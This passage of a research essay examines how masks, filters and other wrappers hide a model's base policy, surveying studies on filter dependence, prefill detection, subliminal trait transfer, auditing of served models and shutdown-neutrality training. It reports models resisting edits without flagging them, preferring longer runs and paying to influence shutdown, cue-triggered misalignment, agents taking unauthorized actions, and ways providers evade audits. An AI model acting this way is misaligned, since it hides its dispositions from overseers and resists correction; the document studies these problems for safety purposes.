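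*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) reports a more complete collapse in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The strongest agent trained only with a mask scored 45.6 with the true mask and −0.9 without it. Its network represented states where an action was valid much like states where it was invalid, because the mask had always made that distinction. Also training the network to predict which actions were valid raised the score to 48.8 with the true mask and to 43.2 with the agent's own predictions in its place.

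Training without a mask causes a different problem, because failures in states where an action is invalid also lower its probability in states where it is valid. In the same game, agents kept trying to go down stairs where there were none, and the action's probability in states with stairs fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The agents eventually recovered and scored 43.9, but recovery took much of the training.

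### Agents that come to depend on a safety filter

Filters that correct a robot's movements can create the same dependence. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight, some of them with a filter and a penalty for each correction. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using a filter, a reward for safe choices, both or neither. The drone results below are returns out of a possible 250, and the navigation results are success rates.

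| Task and training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, no filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Drone, filter and light penalty | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Drone, filter and penalty 100 times as large | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Navigation, neither | not reported | 51.4% |
| Navigation, filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation, safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Navigation, both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

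When its filter was removed, the navigation agent trained with a filter but no safety reward did worse than an agent that had never had a filter. The safety reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement in unfiltered performance, since adding the filter to it raised success by less than one percentage point. The filter helped somewhat more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the movement. Agents trained with both then succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the reward alone. In the drone experiment, a heavy penalty preserved the return once the filter was off, but every version still broke the flight limits at least sometimes.

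A theorem by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, helps explain why a model can come to depend on its filter. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would make a later failure possible. A policy that is optimal in training with this filter gets as much long-run reward as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on. Under such a filter, proposing an unsafe action has the same result as proposing its safe replacement, so training does not favor the safe proposal. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same principle to robots. They learn to avoid unnecessary corrections, and the filter stays on after training.

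Dependence on the filter is therefore a problem mainly when someone removes or changes it. A wrapper added after training doesn't cause this dependence, because removing the wrapper restores the base policy exactly.

### Language models that read their altered outputs

After a wrapper changes part of a language model's output, the model may continue from the change, return to what it would otherwise have written, or generate a comment that the text isn't its own. Researchers study this by prefilling, or writing part of a model's output themselves and letting the model continue.

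Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rephrasings, then inserted text favouring the other answer. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their location, and never flagged untouched text. With the most effective prompt, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

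Detecting a change and resisting it were largely separate. When the inserted text was in its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it didn't flag the insertion. When the inserted text opened its answer, the model flagged the change but still followed it in 28% of cases. Differences in style mainly affected whether models detected an insertion, while conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it. A model can therefore undo part of a wrapper's effect without reporting a change.

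The results were less clear in realistic settings. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted transcripts that showed serious misbehaviour, but there were no examples of its own misbehaviour for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding transcripts it was given, including most of its own successful ones. Hidden formatting tags left by the testing software also revealed some insertions, so part of the apparent self-recognition came from superficial clues.

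*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found weaker detection in four open models. The models did no better than chance unless a prompt warned them that someone might have edited their reasoning, and even then they usually did only modestly better. They were about as good at spotting edits to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests they noticed oddities rather than recognised their own style. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but they could rarely locate a deleted or paraphrased step. Napa and colleagues could not test the strongest commercial models, which don't allow this kind of editing.

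Changing the end of a model's reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer even when the earlier steps were right, according to *Process or Result?* (2025). An internal sign of an error does not ensure that the model will correct it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models had made themselves. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state could rank a correct chain of reasoning above an incorrect one about 95% of the time. Yet the models rated their confidence in incorrect reasoning at 4.55 out of 5, close to the 4.87 for correct reasoning, and the researchers could not use the internal signal to fix the errors.

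These experiments inserted or rewrote whole passages, which most wrappers don't do. A mask or a lower temperature selects tokens to which the model already gave some probability, so its effects are probably harder to notice, unless it forces a very unlikely token. An agent's response also depends heavily on what the wrapper reports back. If the wrapper silently replaces a deletion with a question to the owner, the disk agent treats the question as its own and continues from there. If the wrapper returns an error message instead, the message shows that the deletion is forbidden, and the agent can change its plan for the rest of the run without any change to its weights.

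### Traits that survive filtering

Developers may also train a new model on a wrapped model's outputs. The new model then learns to imitate the wrapped policy, so a filter that removes bad outputs should give it better examples. But filtering does not necessarily remove the first model's other traits.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's trait by training on outputs that don't refer to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out any output that refers to the trait and train a "student", which starts as the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they then ask the student 50 questions, such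 as what its favourite animal is, it can name cats more often than it did before training.

A trait can pass through the filter because filtering, like masking, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the allowed outputs. Suppose loving cats makes the teacher 1.2 times as likely to write one harmless number sequence as another, when the two were equally likely before. Removing every output about cats leaves that ratio unchanged. A student that starts with the same weights may then pick up the trait as it learns to match many such small differences. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), later work found that activation steering with a single vector closely approximates the resulting change in preference.

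*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. However, Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so those results can't easily settle whether the effect requires LoRA.

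The student may also acquire a trait that is similar to the teacher's but not the same. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that transfer clustered among similar traits, so a test for the teacher's exact preference could miss a change. Most of these studies used simple preferences, such as animals and colours, so they are weak evidence about whether a tendency to delete backups would spread the same way.

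A judge model can pass a trait to the student model it scores, even if the student never sees the judge's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge with a hidden preference. The student picked up the preference through small differences in the scores, and removing those differences stopped the transfer. The study detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different models. Transfer through scores matters for outside scores as well as for filters, since developers may use the same reward model to steer one system and train the next.

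*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes consensus decoding, a wrapper proposed by Narang and colleagues as a defence for cases where several datasets exist for the same task and only a minority carry a trait. The wrapper keeps the trait out of the final outputs, but a model trained on one of the affected datasets still acquires it.

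## What a wrapped model's behaviour no longer shows

A wrapper can prevent an observer from telling what the model would do without it. Suppose a second disk agent deletes the backups with probability 0.90 and splits the remaining 0.10 across the other actions in the same proportions as the first agent does.

| Policy | Ask the owner | Compress old logs | Delete old logs | Delete backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
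| First agent, unwrapped | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Second agent, unwrapped | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.900 |
| Either agent, with the mask | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0 |

With the mask on, the two policies are identical in this situation, so no number of test runs can distinguish the agents by their actions. The KL divergence between base and wrapped policy is 0.105 for the first agent and 2.303 for the second, but computing it requires the base policies. If the mask works by redrawing until it gets an allowed action, response times might reveal the second agent, because it needs 10 draws on average instead of 1.1. A mask that edits the probabilities before the draw doesn't create this timing difference.

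Other wrappers can mislead an observer instead. If a wrapper replaces each deletion of backups with a question to the owner, the first agent asks 20% of the time and the second asks 91%, so the second agent looks more careful even though it is more dangerous.

### Which wrappers an observer can undo

Some wrappers change the probabilities without losing information, so an observer who knows the settings can recover the original probabilities. To undo a temperature $T$, the observer raises each wrapped probability to the power $T$ and rescales. To undo a tilt, the observer divides each wrapped probability by $e^{s(a)/\beta}$ and rescales.

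An observer who knows $n$ and the ranking of the actions can also reverse best-of-n. With $n = 4$ and space freed as the score, the running totals of the disk agent's wrapped probabilities are 0.0001, 0.1296, 0.6561 and 1. Their fourth roots are 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and the differences between successive roots, starting from 0, are the base probabilities of 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Wrapper | What the observer must know | What the wrapped probabilities reveal |
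|---|---|---|
| Temperature above zero | The temperature | The whole base policy |
| Tilting with finite scores | The scores and the strength | The whole base policy |
| Average with a second policy | That policy and its weight | The whole base policy |
| Best-of-n | n and the ranking | The whole base policy |
| Quantilizer | q and the ranking | Base probabilities of the top actions, and a minimum for the one on the boundary |
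| Top-p | p | Ratios between the kept actions, and that the cut removed at most 1 − p |
| Mask | The forbidden actions | Ratios between the allowed actions |
| Greedy choice | Nothing | The most probable action |

The first four rows assume that the observer knows the wrapped probabilities exactly. An observer who sees only actions has to estimate them, which can take an impractical number of runs. At a temperature of 0.1, the first disk agent deletes the backups about once in ten million runs. The formula for undoing the temperature still works, but the observer would need tens of millions of runs to use it. For a language model, the observer would also have to repeat the estimate for every possible preceding text.

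If the scores behind a tilt are secret, the wrapped policy could have come from any base policy with the same support, because for each one some set of scores would produce what the observer sees.

### What logs can restore

Anyone who runs a mask can record the probability it removes at each step, which would be 0.10 for the first disk agent and 0.90 for the second. Multiplying the wrapped probabilities by one minus the removed probability recovers the base probabilities of the allowed actions. Recording it takes almost no extra work, since the mask already uses it to rescale the probabilities of the other actions.

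A filter that sees only the chosen action can record its intervention rate, the share of choices it blocks. Over many runs in the same situation, this rate approaches the removed probability, but each run shows only whether the filter intervened. If a model has a 0.001 probability of choosing a forbidden action, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will pass without an intervention. A mask would log the 0.001 at the first step.

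An average of either number can hide an agent that is certain to choose a forbidden action in a few situations and never chooses one elsewhere. Logs also cover only the situations that the wrapped agent reaches. If the mask always stops the agent from deleting backups, the log contains nothing about what the model would do after deleting them.

### When the check misses a bad action

Both numbers count only what the check recognises, so a low removed probability can mean either a safe model or a poor check. Suppose the second disk agent's 0.90 consists of 0.30 for the standard delete command and 0.60 for a script that destroys the same files, and the mask recognises only the command. The log then shows a removed probability of 0.30, which looks much better than 0.90, but the wrapped agent destroys the backups with probability 0.60/0.70, or 0.857. If the mask recognised neither method, the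 log would show zero.

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define the two error rates needed to tell these cases apart. Their employer, Enkrypt AI, sells filters of this kind. The miss rate $m$, which they call residual risk, is the share of harmful outputs that the filter accepts, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of safe outputs that it rejects. If a share $h$ of the model's outputs is harmful, the intervention rate is

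$$i = (1-m)\,h + f\,(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{i-f}{1-m-f}$$

A filter's intervention rate can differ from the share of outputs that are harmful, because filters make errors. If a filter wrongly flags a tenth of safe outputs, it can have an intervention rate of 10% on a model that never produces anything harmful. Filters also miss harmful outputs. Kuamr and colleagues cite an evaluation in which language models used as moderators caught as few as 43.1% of violations. At that catch rate, with no false alarms, a 10% intervention rate would mean that about 23% of outputs were harmful and that more than half of those got through.

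Measuring the error rates requires outputs with reliable labels, and rates measured on one model may not apply to another that misbehaves differently. Einbinder and colleagues analyse their safety filter in a favourable case, where its estimate of safety is never wrong by more than a fixed amount. With a threshold of 0.5 and errors of at most 0.1, the filter can wrongly admit only tokens whose true chance of a safe ending is between 0.4 and 0.5. A kind of harm missing from the filter's training data could produce a much larger error.

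### Comparing a served model with its published weights

Customers of a commercial model rarely see such logs. But if the model's weights are public, a customer can run the model and compare its responses with the provider's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to the published model, then pairs up responses to the same prompt and counts the positions where the two match. If both sets of responses come from the same policy, pairs drawn across the two sets should match at about as many positions, on average, as pairs drawn within one set.

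With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The altered models carried a watermark or were quantised, meaning their weights had been rounded to save memory and computation. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest rounding, from 32 to 16 bits. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is a model as offered by one provider. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers. Together AI was one of the providers whose endpoints all passed.

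A few hundred responses can't reveal a change to rare behaviour. If a mask removed an action that the published model takes in one of every 10,000 responses, 250 responses from the published model would have only a 2.5% chance of containing that action.

The test also needs a reference to compare against. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, points out that an auditor of a closed model can compare its responses only with earlier ones from the same interface. This comparison can reveal a change, but a wrapper in place since the first day looks like part of the model.

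### Watching for changes over time

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves that small changes to a model's weights become almost undetectable as the temperature approaches zero (greedy choice), unless two or more tokens tie for first place. A tie makes detection very easy, because the slightest change breaks it and the model settles on one token.

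Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding makes them common enough to use. The researchers sent short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that got more than one answer. They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch to an entirely different model.

Some interfaces return log probabilities alongside the text, and these recover much more information. They show the model's probabilities before any temperature is applied, though only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and compared the average log probabilities of the first output token over time. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months, hourly checks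 of 189 endpoints found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### Telling a different model from different settings

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, sampling cutoffs, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, so a test that flags every difference in output raises many false alarms. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *KBF* that Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 29 of 30 services that used the right model with varied instructions, temperatures and reference documents.

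One way around this is to estimate the settings and correct for them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs the advertised model's weights and calculates how improbable each of the provider's responses is under that model. It finds the temperature at which the responses as a whole look typical, then counts those that are still far too improbable. This can reveal a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. On 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows how often the method detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with a substitute model.

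| Advertised model | Substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | Previous release, outside provider | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | Previous release, outside provider | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | Previous release, developer's platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 100% | 100% |
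| Gemma-4-31B, short answers | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 56% | 89% | 100% |

The second and third rows involve the same substitute model from two different platforms. It is usually caught on one and almost never on the other, apparently because of how each platform serves it.

Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing knowledge instead of style. They collect obscure numerical questions that the genuine model always answers the same way, even if wrongly, and count how often the suspect service gives a different answer. The method detected all 155 substitutions where the replacement model was cheaper or in the same price class, with no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. It also made no errors when the settings varied. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints from services that resell access to other companies' models.

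These methods are designed to tolerate different settings, so passing them is evidence of which model is running but provides little evidence about its wrapper. A provider could add a mask that blocks the model from deleting backups, and the model could still give all the expected answers to factual questions.

A failed audit is also ambiguous. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that text alone can't prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. The paper also describes two ways to escape detection. A service may behave normally on average but occasionally send a request to a badly altered copy, or a dishonest provider may recognise audit questions and answer only those with the genuine model.

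Such doubts affect published safety results. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 research papers that had used unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. Some harmfulness scores were lower than the official models' scores and others were higher, in some cases nearly double. A researcher who measured safety through such a service could have overestimated or underestimated the named model's risk.

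### Checking the draw itself

An auditor can check much more if the provider shares the seed, the number that determines the random draws used in sampling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that most modern serving software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor using the same weights, settings and seed should get the same token, unless rounding differences change the result. In the paper's tests, over 98% of tokens matched, and 300 tokens were enough for near-perfect detection of a model rounded to 4 bits. For Llama 3.1 8B, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 became clear within a few thousand tokens. The same change was harder to detect for a larger Qwen model when the provider and auditor used different chips.

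Other methods compare the model's internal activations, but they can't verify the draw, because a provider could write any text, run the model over it and report genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues cite a real error in the draw, a bug at Anthropic that systematically kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks.

Sharing a seed helps only an auditor who has the weights. For closed models, a provider could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular model with particular settings, without revealing the weights or hidden instructions. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes such a system, which also covers random sampling. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, so providers are unlikely to prove every response from a large model soon.

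### A watermark that leaves the probabilities unchanged

If the provider keeps the seed secret, the same kind of draw can act as a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets the provider recognise its own text later. At each step, a secret key and the preceding text determine a number $u_a$ between 0 and 1 for every token $a$. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. The system picks the token with the largest $u_a^{1/\pi(a)}$.

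This rule preserves the model's probabilities. The quantity $u_a^{1/\pi(a)}$ is below $x$ with probability $x^{\pi(a)}$, so its density is $\pi(a)\,x^{\pi(a)-1}$. All the other tokens' quantities are below $x$ with probability $x^{1-\pi(a)}$. The chance that token $a$ wins is therefore

$$\int_0^1 \pi(a)\,x^{\pi(a)-1}\,x^{1-\pi(a)}\,dx = \pi(a)$$

Averaged over keys, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is zero, as with speculative decoding. But someone with the key can detect the watermark by recalculating the numbers for the chosen tokens. These numbers average 0.5 in ordinary text, while in watermarked text the number for a token chosen with probability $\pi(a)$ averages $1/(1+\pi(a))$. With probabilities like the first disk agent's, the overall average would be about 0.75, which over 20 tokens is nearly four standard deviations above 0.5. When the model is certain of the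 next token, the average is again 0.5, so that token can't help reveal the watermark.

The watermark that Gao and colleagues tested raises the logits of selected tokens. This changes the policy, so an auditor can detect the watermark without a key. Their test would not detect a watermark that preserves the policy, provided that the numbers used to sample tokens differ between requests. If the same prompt always produced the same numbers, all ten responses to it would be identical and the auditor would notice. A provider can avoid this by switching between many keys, but must then try each key when checking a text.

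### What providers disclose

A reader would need to know the temperature, any cuts, the filters in use and how often they intervened to infer a wrapped model's base policy from its test results. Results from the same tests with the filters switched off would be more direct evidence. Customers often don't know even the basic settings. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which pass requests on to other companies' models. Users could not see which model received a request or which sampling settings the gateway applied, and the study found cases where a gateway had silently substituted another model.

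Only two of the nine providers that Gao and colleagues audited in 2024 disclosed techniques that alter a model's output distribution. One mentioned reusing stored answers to similar requests, and the other mentioned quantisation. Mei and colleagues found in 2026 that providers still usually don't document their sampling settings. Six of the 36 endpoints they probed appeared not to apply the temperature that the customer requested. An earlier study by the same group found that one developer's own service applied a penalty for repeating words. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their calibration, their method wrongly flagged that service in 27% of audits of its short answers.

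Asking providers directly has not helped much. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues contacted four companies about suspected changes in 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it changes its models regularly.

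## Whether a safe wrapped system contains a safe model

A company whose masked disk agent has never lost a backup may want to use the same model elsewhere. The agent's record is weaker support for this than it seems, according to an argument with three premises:

- A wrapper changes a system's actions but not the model's dispositions, meaning what the model would do in a given situation with nothing added.
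- The wrapper can be missing, misconfigured or wrong about which actions are harmful.
- People judge the model by how the wrapped system behaves.

If all this is true, people may trust the model in situations the wrapper doesn't cover. The model may still be safe there, but its record under the wrapper is poor evidence that it is.

### How well the premises hold

It is almost true by definition that a wrapper doesn't change the model's dispositions, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The exceptions are a policy that keeps training under its wrapper and, within a single run, a language model that reads its own altered outputs.

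Suppose the company thinks its model is equally likely to be either of the two disk agents that look identical behind the mask, one with a 0.10 probability of deleting the backups and the other with 0.90. A thousand clean runs with the mask on would leave those odds even, so the company should still expect a deletion with probability 0.50 on a server without the mask. The safer model is nine times as likely to produce a clean run without the mask, so even one such run would raise the company's confidence that it has the safer model to 0.90 and lower the expected chance of a deletion on the next unmasked run to 0.18.

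Models sometimes run without their usual safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had deliberately turned off its models' normal cyber safeguards for a test, and that in one case an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models the company never planned to release. Filters on public products don't cover such models. A thief who copied a model's weights would also get the model without its wrapper. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic is building new computing systems to make such theft harder.

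Outsiders are more likely than developers to judge a model by its wrapped behaviour, because developers can test the model with its safeguards off. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the version of an Anthropic model without safeguards, which Anthropic judged too great a cyber risk to release publicly. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has guardrails that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. Anthropic therefore distinguished the safety of the guarded version from the safety of the model. But the Center for AI Safety points out that Fable could also pose serious risks if users can easily get around the safeguards.

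### Training models to be neutral about shutdown

An experiment on shutdown lets us compare changing a model with changing only its outputs. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) address the concern that an AI agent with the wrong goals might resist shutdown. They want agents to have no preference about how long they run, but to work well for however long that is. They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random.

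Their training method presents the same choice many times and rewards the agent in each round with

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the value of what the agent achieves, and $m$ is the most it could achieve in a run of the length it chose. The exponent depends on the round number $i$, the number of available lengths $k$, and the number of earlier rounds $a$ in which the agent chose the same length. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.9.

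Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the longer one in three of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, choosing the longer one again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the shorter one multiplies it by 1.11. The agent would benefit from alternating, but it can't observe or remember its earlier choices. Its best policy is to pick each length with equal probability and then do the task as well as it can.

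The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies this method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts describes a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offers a better and a worse result for each of two running times, one ending at the default shutdown time and one longer. After training, both models chose almost evenly between the two running times on 500 prompts about new tasks, and almost always picked the better result.

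Another 500 prompts tested a kind of choice that was absent from training. In one, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, after which the speech would score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, after which it would score 9. The model can change the chances to 30% and 70%, but the effort lowers either score by one point. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would make the change. A model that was neutral about length would not, because the effort makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

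| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The training carried over only partly to the new kind of choice, since a fully neutral model would never pay. In control prompts, Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its work at either length. Neutrality doesn't require that reluctance, so Llama may have learned a broader tendency to leave its shutdown time alone. Qwen came closer to the intended pattern. Both models only answered multiple-choice questions, so the results are early evidence about agents that could act to prevent a shutdown.

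### What a wrapper that randomised the choice would do

The alternatives listed in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* are also training methods, but a wrapper is a useful thought experiment. Suppose it detects when the model is choosing between a shorter and a longer run, and rescales the options so that each length has a total probability of 0.5. For a prompt where the untrained Qwen gives the longer run a probability of 0.995, the wrapper multiplies the shorter run's probability by 100. The KL divergence of the wrapped distribution from the original is 1.96 nats, so the wrapper largely determines the choice.

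The wrapped system would choose between the lengths perfectly at random, slightly more evenly than the trained models, so it would have no preference between them by the behavioural definition. But its work might be worse. The untrained Qwen almost never chose a shorter run, so its perfect score for the quality of its choices is little evidence of how well it would do in a shorter run.

The wrapper and the training differ most on the prompts about paying. If the wrapper detects only direct choices between lengths, the average probability of paying stays at 0.620 for Qwen and 0.418 for Llama. If it also randomises the choice of whether to pay, both averages become 0.5, which is better for Qwen but worse for Llama. Training lowered both well below 0.5, so it did more than randomise the models' choices.

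A mask that forbade paying would do better than training, because it would reduce the probability of paying to zero. But the developer would have to foresee that choice and write a rule to detect it. Training, by contrast, affected a kind of choice that the training prompts did not include.

This thought experiment shows that a claim about preferences has to specify which system it describes and in which situations, but it doesn't refute the behavioural definition. A model that strongly prefers longer runs might write to its operator to argue for a later shutdown. A wrapper that randomised only explicit choices of run length would let the message through, so the wrapped system would still show a preference. If a wrapper covered every way the model could act on this preference, anyone who defines preference by behaviour should accept that the whole system is neutral, even though the model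 inside it is not.

Wrappers can also create preferences in this sense. Greedy choice always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the trained models would again prefer one length to the other, with no change to their weights. But it would also make them almost stop paying, because paying is the most likely choice on only 0.6% of prompts for Qwen and on none for Llama. Cullen and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so their results describe the base policies.

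### The case for keeping safety in a separate layer

Only the whole system acts in the world, so if the mask catches every command that would destroy the backups, and nobody can run the model without the mask, what the model would otherwise have done makes no difference to the company. This is a good reason to trust a particular installation, but not to trust the same model in another product, in the developer's internal systems or in the hands of a thief.

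A wrapper is also easier to inspect and change than a model's weights. An engineer can read a list of forbidden commands, correct a mistake in it within minutes and remove it without affecting anything the model has learned. Developers can go back to an older copy of the weights, but can't easily find and undo one unwanted effect of training. This advantage applies mainly to masks and shields with explicit rules, since a learned classifier can be as hard to interpret as the model it checks. Easy removal is also a weakness, because an unauthorized person may be able to remove the wrapper too.

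Another reason to add preferences late comes from economics. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) compares two ways of building a system that makes a prediction and acts on it. Developers can include the user's preferences in training, or train the model only to predict accurately and apply the preferences afterwards.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a file is still in use. If keeping an unused file costs a company 1 unit and deleting a used one costs 9, the company should keep every file whose probability is at least

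$$\frac{1}{1+9} = 0.1$$

A company that considers both mistakes equally bad should use 0.5 instead. An accurate model can serve both companies. But if training builds in how bad the first company considers each mistake, the model may learn less about the difference between a file at 0.3 and one at 0.7, because that company would keep both. The second company would delete one and keep the other, and no later adjustment can restore a distinction the model never learned. Gans calls this loss a "capability tax".

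Gans proves that, under certain conditions, accurate prediction followed by a separate decision rule is at least as good as building preferences into the model, for every decision based on expected value. The main condition is that building in preferences makes extra information less valuable during training. For one common way of weighting mistakes, this holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. The proof also assumes that users apply the best decision rule. When people find probabilities hard to use, building preferences into the model can work better because it spares them the calculation.

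Gans extends the analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, treating it as a form of tilting. This training helps when the objective is stable and correct. When objectives vary, it makes the model less adaptable, and when the learned reward is wrong, it can make the error worse.

This supports using wrappers for preferences that vary between users or may change, such as how much risk a company will accept to free disk space. It gives less support for using them in place of training on standards that should apply everywhere, such as not destroying other people's data, because a model that relies entirely on a later stage to avoid harm is more dangerous when that stage is missing. A language model's base policy also differs from Gans's predictor because the policy's probabilities determine what the model does, not just what it reports to someone else.

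### Training can also hide behaviour

Retraining a model can leave the same gap between how it behaves in tests and how it behaves elsewhere. Earlier work showed that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several proposed remedies, using models that had learned from bad examples. They asked each model eight open questions 100 times, with and without a cue that resembled the bad training examples.

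| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
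| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue can be ordinary. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After training on these recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

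Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues applied this remedy to examples that teach GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a prompt asks for a particular format. In tests with that format but no other instruction, seven of ten trained models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with an average of 31% for models trained without the remedy. When the test prompt included the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character, which is almost the opposite of the training instruction.

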